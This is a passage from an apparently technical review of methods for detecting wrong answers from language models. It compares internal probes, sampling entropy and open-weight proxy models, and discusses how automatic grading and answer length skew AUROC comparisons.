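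| Both sides train on marked answers | Undecided. Follow-up questions lead in the one direct test | Weak, because the hidden-state probe in that test was a basic one |
| Trained probe against sampling, on familiar data | The probe, by a wide margin on long answers and a smaller, less regular one on short answers | Firm for long answers, moderate for short ones |
| Trained probe against sampling, on unfamiliar data | Sampling, if the probe's training data was narrow. A probe with broad training data can keep its lead | Moderate. The favourable result for probes comes from one team |

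The second row matters most to an outsider and has the least evidence. If predictors trained on a closed model's replies can match good probes, hidden states are convenient for error detection but not necessary. If good probes are clearly better, a customer can't close the gap by marking more answers. A fair test would give both methods the same marked answers, apply the probe to the hidden states at the exact answer, and include questions from subjects that neither method was trained on.

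### How the marking can change the winner

All of these comparisons depend on deciding which answers are wrong, and automatic marking can badly misjudge this. A common measure, ROUGE-L, scores an answer by the words it has in common with the answer key, in the same order. It combines the fraction of the answer's words that match with the fraction of the key's words that match. The next table applies ROUGE-L to two answers.

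| Answer key | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.29 | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | The capital of Australia is not Canberra | 0.92 | No |

Counting every score above 0.5 as right would misgrade both answers. Vashurin and colleagues therefore also used AlignScore, a trained model that judges whether one text supports another. For summaries, they found that conditional pointwise mutual information did far better than all the other methods when they measured quality with ROUGE-L, but not when they used AlignScore.

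Length makes the problem worse. In the first row of the table, the true answer gets a low mark because it is a full sentence. A full sentence also has a lower total probability than one word, so an uncertainty score based on that probability will be high. The mark and the score then agree for a reason unrelated to truth, which raises the AUROC. Agnimo and colleagues cite Santilli and colleagues (2025), who showed that, with this kind of marking, answer length can perform about as well as serious uncertainty estimators. They also cite Ielanskyi and colleagues (2025), who found that changing the marking method substantially reorders the rankings and proposed averaging over several judges.

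Length can also predict errors when people label them. Agnimo and colleagues used a dataset in which human annotators had marked any passage in an answer that a supplied text didn't support. On Llama 2 13B, counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than every uncertainty estimator in the study. AttentionScore came next with 0.69, and its scores also tended to rise with length. Length predicted errors because one unsupported passage made the whole answer count as wrong. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing one, a two-sentence answer has a 19% chance and a ten-sentence answer has a 65% chance.

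When Agnimo and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the token count had an average AUROC of just 0.54 to 0.57. Two estimators based on token probabilities still had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 on Mistral 7B, but fell to about chance or below on the Llama models. Length therefore doesn't explain all the results, but any comparison on long answers should include it as a baseline.

Using a language model as judge seems less damaging. Agnimo and colleagues repeated their marking with a second judge, which was more lenient on long answers, but the ranking of the estimators stayed about the same.

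A trained probe raises a different concern, because it can learn the judge's mistakes. Obeso and colleagues tested their labeling on passages into which they had inserted errors. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Suppose the labels in the main test were equally unreliable and the mistakes were random. If a is the share of truly invented details among those labeled invented, and b is their share among those labeled supported, a detector that always knew the truth would have a measured AUROC of

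1/2 + (a − b)/2

With half the details truly invented, a is 0.84 and b is 0.19, which gives 0.82. Changing that proportion would not raise the result meaningfully. Yet the probes scored 0.85 to 0.91 on long answers. Either the labels were more accurate on ordinary answers than on the inserted errors, or the probes had partly learned to predict which details Claude would flag. Both are plausible. The second could happen if Claude flagged obscure but real people because they were hard to find on the web, and a probe learned to treat obscure names as invented.

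Semantic entropy can't benefit from such habits, because it isn't trained on the labels. Some of the probes' lead on long answers may therefore come from using the same judge for training and evaluation. The shared judge is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the lead is so large and the 70B model's probe also beat sampling on trivia and mathematics, where the correct answers are known in advance.

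### Mistakes the model repeats with confidence

If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample, comparing the samples gives no sign of the error. The hidden states might still differ from those behind a correct answer, which is the strongest reason to expect internal access to help. Whether they differ probably depends on why the model is wrong. If it has learned that the capital is Canberra but writes "Sydney" because that name often appears near "Australia", the hidden states could contain traces of the right answer. If its training text taught it that Sydney is the capital, it would produce the false answer in much the same way as a true one, and a probe would have little to detect.

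Orgad and colleagues picked out correct answers that a model rarely gave, which is evidence of the first kind of mistake. But the correct answer had to appear in at least one of 30 samples, which excluded cases where the model always made the same mistake.

Probes also seem to have an advantage on long answers, where the linear probe did much better than token entropy. Token entropy is low when the model gives one next token a high probability, so the gap may come from invented details that the model generated with high confidence. But token entropy is also high when the model splits probability between two good wordings, so false alarms could explain part of the gap.

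Other evidence suggests that confident mistakes are hard to detect from a model's internal states too. Orgad and colleagues' probes had trouble recognizing consistent mistakes, and Ying and colleagues' probes mostly missed answers in which a model gave in to a user, unless the probes' training data included such cases. Semantic entropy probes don't help, because they learn to predict semantic entropy, which misses these errors.

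Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe built on one model could detect invented details in another model's answers without using the second model's hidden states. Its AUROC was usually only 2 to 4 points lower than on the first model's answers. Much of what the probe detects must therefore be available to any capable model that reads the text, rather than a sign of error found only inside the model that wrote it. Probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model lacked the knowledge to recognize the mistakes.

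A direct test of what a probe adds to semantic entropy would use only questions on which all the samples agree. Semantic entropy gives all of these questions the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, and the probe's contribution is anything above that. Someone with the weights could use sampling to detect the errors that vary and a probe to break the ties. Suppose a model repeats 40% of its wrong answers every time, which limits semantic entropy to an AUROC of 0.80. If the probe gives a repeated wrong answer a higher error score than a right one 65% of the time, the limit rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.86. At 90%, it would be 0.96. A customer of a closed model has to break the same ties with evidence from the text, such as the model's stated confidence or its replies to follow-up questions.

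## Using an open model to estimate a closed model's uncertainty

A customer who can't see a closed model's log-probabilities or hidden states can download an open-weight model and use its values instead. The customer sends a question to the closed model, then runs the question and answer through the open model to get the probability it gives each token of the answer. If the closed model names Sydney as Australia's capital and the open model gives "Sydney" a low probability, the customer has a reason to doubt the answer. Researchers call the open model a proxy or surrogate. The method needs only one answer from the closed model, and one pass through a small proxy takes little compute.

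### Llama 2 as a proxy for GPT-4

In an early test, *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) found that LLaMA's probabilities were noticeably worse than GPT-3's own at picking out false sentences that GPT-3 had written. One reason was that LLaMA gave low probabilities to text in a style unlike its own.

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 70B answered each question itself, and they took its probability for its own choice as the confidence in the closed model's answer. They also combined this number with the closed model's stated confidence:

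combined = (1 − α) × stated confidence + α × proxy's confidence

For GPT-4, the best α was 0.4. The table gives average AUROCs over 12 datasets, with up to 250 questions from each.

| Closed model | Its accuracy | Stated confidence | Llama 2's confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude v1.3 | 66% | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

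Llama 2, which got 59% of the questions right, was most useful for GPT-3.5, which was about as accurate. For GPT-4, Llama 2's confidence scores were barely better than asking GPT-4 for its own. Combining the two models' scores did better, mainly because GPT-4 gave the same confidence, 0.9, on half of the questions, and Llama 2's scores could rank the questions within that group. Giving Llama 2's scores a weight (α) of just 0.001, which does little more than break ties, produced an AUROC of 0.692.

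Shrivastava and colleagues got their best result for GPT-4, 0.741, by also asking it for its confidence several times. These models are now old and the exact figures matter little, but a proxy can still break ties between answers from any model that states its confidence in round numbers.

### Training a proxy to imitate the closed model

In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (May 2026), Cui, Ma and colleagues first train the proxy to write like the closed model. They start by collecting about 100 prompts, half from real conversations and half from the dataset used for the test. The closed model answers each prompt 15 times, once at a temperature near 0 and 14 times at a higher one. The researchers drop very short or repetitive answers, then keep the low-temperature answer and the nine most similar to it. The resulting 1,000 or so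 answers represent what the closed model is most likely to write.

The proxy, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, then learns from these answers with the help of a second model called a discriminator. The discriminator tries to tell the closed model's answers from the proxy's. The proxy's training minimizes

L = L_task + λ × L_reg

where L_task is high when the proxy gives the closed model's tokens a low probability, L_reg is high when the discriminator recognizes the proxy's own answers as imitations, and λ sets the balance between them. The two models train in alternation until the discriminator can hardly tell the answers apart.

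To check a new answer, the researchers run it through the trained proxy and read the logits at each token. They keep the K highest logits, set any negative ones to zero, and calculate

EU = K / Σ(logit + 1)

where EU stands for epistemic uncertainty. With logits of 4, 3 and 1 for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, EU is 3/11, or 0.27. With logits of 14, 13 and 11, the probabilities are exactly the same but EU is only 0.07. The method treats large logits as a sign of knowledge, which log-probabilities could not show even if the closed model returned them. It multiplies EU by a measure of how evenly the logits are spread, and averages the result over the most doubtful fifth of the tokens.

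### Checking the reported gains

Cui and colleagues report average gains of 18.2% in AUROC and 22.9% in AUPR over the strongest methods that need only text. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. If a user accepts the answers that look most reliable, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the user accepts. Suppose four answers, ranked from most to least reliable, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The user gets the first right answer by accepting one answer, for a precision of 1, and gets the second by accepting three, for a precision of 0.67. The AUPR is the average of these two precisions, 0.83. A random ranking has an AUPR of about the share of answers that are right, so AUPR also depends on how often the model is right.

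Both gains are relative, and both apply only to GPT-4.

| Average over three datasets, GPT-4 | Strongest text-only baseline | Trained proxy | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.620 | 0.732 | 11 | 18.2% |
| AUPR | 0.743 | 0.913 | 17 | 22.9% |

The AUPR gain is hard to interpret. On biomedical questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.658 and an AUPR of 0.578, while the proxy had 0.699 and 0.874. A 4-point lead in AUROC would be very unlikely to come with a 30-point lead in AUPR if both methods had ranked the same answers. The two sets of scores may come from samples with different shares of correct answers.

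The AUROC gain is more believable, but it was measured against weak baselines. The sampling methods used a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers vary less than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used in *Nature*. The comparison also left out stated confidence, which did well in Wang and Zhang's benchmark.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was the only target that was actually closed. The other two, Llama 2 70B and Qwen3-32B, stood in for closed models. Their weights are open, so the researchers could compare the proxy with the targets' own logits.

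### A second opinion

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, training the Llama proxy raised its AUROC for GPT-4's answers only from 0.778 to 0.808. The strongest text-only baseline had 0.661. About four fifths of the trained proxy's lead over that baseline therefore came from using a different model to assess the answers, and the rest came from training it to imitate GPT-4.

The proxy even did better than the target's own logits. For Llama 2 70B, the proxy reached an average AUROC of 0.719, compared with 0.652 for a similar calculation on the target's logits. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because small models are less overconfident. Another possible explanation is that the proxy belongs to a newer generation than Llama 2 and contains knowledge that contradicts some of Llama 2's false answers. The results for Qwen3-32B fit this explanation, because that model is newer than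 the proxy and the proxy's lead was only about 1 point.

An open model used as a proxy has knowledge from different training, so it can detect an error that the closed model's computation shows no sign of. This is consistent with the rule that sampled text can't reveal more about errors than the computation that produced it, because the extra information comes from the proxy. But the proxy's score then measures how plausible the answer is according to the proxy, which may differ a lot from how uncertain the closed model was.

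### Do models find the same questions hard?

A proxy that knows less than the closed model can still help if both struggle with the same questions, and there is fairly good evidence that different models do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models from Alibaba, Meta and Google with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Some of this agreement is chance, since two models that each get 70% right would agree on 58% of questions even if their errors were unrelated.

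Ashuach and colleagues also trained probes to predict a model's errors from the hidden states of that model or another as it read the question. Probes trained on another model's hidden states usually did about as well as those trained on the model's own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly reports that two models with about 70 billion parameters predicted each other's correctness from the question about as well as their own.

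When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states did have an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but they still had none on mathematics. This makes sense if mathematical difficulty depends mostly on the problem, while factual errors depend on what a particular model learned.

Similarity between models also has a drawback, because similar models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models and mostly used questions with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.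 More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Suppose a proxy also fails on three quarters of the questions the closed model gets wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it agrees with 45% of the closed model's mistakes and will probably rate many of them as reliable. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when one model marks another's answers, because the marking model accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Open-ended questions have more possible wrong answers, so the overlap may be smaller. Still, replacing a weak proxy with a better one could remove some false alarms and add some shared mistakes.

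### When only one model knows the fact

The next table uses invented probabilities for the question about Australia's capital. It compares a proxy that rates the closed model's answer, as in the 2026 method, with one that reports confidence in its own answer, as Llama 2 did for GPT-4.

| Who knows the capital | Closed model's answer | Proxy's probability for that answer | Proxy's confidence in its own answer |
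|---|---|---|---|
| Only the closed model | Canberra | 0.30 | 0.40 (Sydney) |
| Only the proxy | Sydney | 0.04 | 0.95 (Canberra) |
| Neither, and both believe it is Sydney | Sydney | 0.90 | 0.90 (Sydney) |

In the first row, both scores are low, so the customer would doubt a correct answer. In the second, rating the closed model's answer catches the error, but the proxy's confidence in its own answer is high, so a customer using that score would miss it. Both scores miss the error in the third row.

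The first row is the most troublesome for a company that pays for a leading closed model because it can answer questions about rare facts. A proxy with 3 billion parameters can answer far fewer of these questions correctly, so its false alarms will tend to fall on the ones for which the company needed the better model. A larger proxy isn't always better, though. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) used open models to score GPT-4o's answers about images, and a proxy with 7 billion parameters had a higher AUROC (0.893) than one with 11 billion (0.839).

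### Training the proxy on marked answers

The proxy can also learn from answers marked right or wrong. QueRE does this with a closed model's replies to follow-up questions, but *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) needs only the original question and answer. It trains an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 32,000 marked answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to estimate the probability that an answer is correct.

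| What the trained proxy has to rank | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New answers from the seven models | 0.862 |
| Answers from 13 models not used in training, on average | 0.814 |
| Answers from GPT-6 Astra, one of the 13 | 0.804 |
| Answers within a single benchmark, averaged over 20 benchmarks | 0.793 |
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | 0.726 |

The best untrained method that needs only one reply combines stated confidence and answer length. It had an AUROC of 0.649 on the same test questions. Some of the trained proxy's lead comes from recognizing hard benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues normally give it the benchmark and model that each answer comes from, and its AUROC fell to 0.813 when they left these out. The last row is better evidence that the proxy's estimate depends on the answer itself, because a score based only on the question's difficulty would give 0.5 there.

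Without training, the same open model was slightly worse than guessing at predicting the closed models' errors on these questions. Hayes and colleagues sampled five of its answers and used their disagreement as the predictor, which gave an AUROC of 0.467. Sampling also stayed near chance when they applied it to Llama 3.1 8B's own answers on hard questions, so the use of a proxy wasn't the only problem.

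### Keeping the proxy up to date

If the provider changes the hosted model, a proxy trained to imitate the old version will be out of date. Retraining it with Cui and colleagues' method takes only about 1,500 short answers, plus a few extra for discarded prompts. But the method collects answers at two temperatures, and customers of GPT-6 Astra can't set the temperature.

*Pinocchio* seems to work better on new models. Its ranking of answers largely carried over to the 13 new models, but its percentages were less reliable. On four of those models, the percentages were off by 26 points on average, and adjusting them with 100 marked answers cut the error to 8 points or less. A customer who can't get 100 answers marked could still use the ranking, but wouldn't know whether it works on their own questions.

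Training a proxy on a closed model's outputs may also breach the provider's terms. Imitating a model's answers is distillation, the practice behind the commercial dispute between Anthropic and its competitors, so a customer should check whether the terms allow it. They may forbid it even for a small error detector that hardly competes with the provider's model. An untrained proxy avoids this problem, and on TruthfulQA its AUROC was only 3 points lower than the trained proxy's.

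### What this adds to the case for open weights

These methods give users of closed models a reason to want open ones. Users can't read GPT-6 Astra's logits, but they can read those of Llama or Qwen and use them to catch some of Astra's mistakes. Researchers also need open models to test proxies on, because they can check a proxy against the internal numbers it replaces only if they can read those numbers.

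Whose uncertainty the score reflects doesn't matter much for finding wrong answers, but it matters a great deal for studying the closed model itself. Two models can write the same answer after quite different computations, so a proxy can't show whether a closed model represented the right answer but gave another, or whether it has a hidden objective. Answering those questions still requires access to the closed model.

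The benefit also doesn't seem to require the release of very capable models. In Cui and colleagues' test, a proxy with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 8 billion, and a version of *Pinocchio* with 0.8 billion kept 99% of the largest version's AUROC. *Generalized Correctness Models* reports, though, that a stronger model judges answers better when it can see them, so larger proxies may be worthwhile on harder questions. But the open models researchers have used successfully so far already have public weights and are far smaller than Kimi K3.
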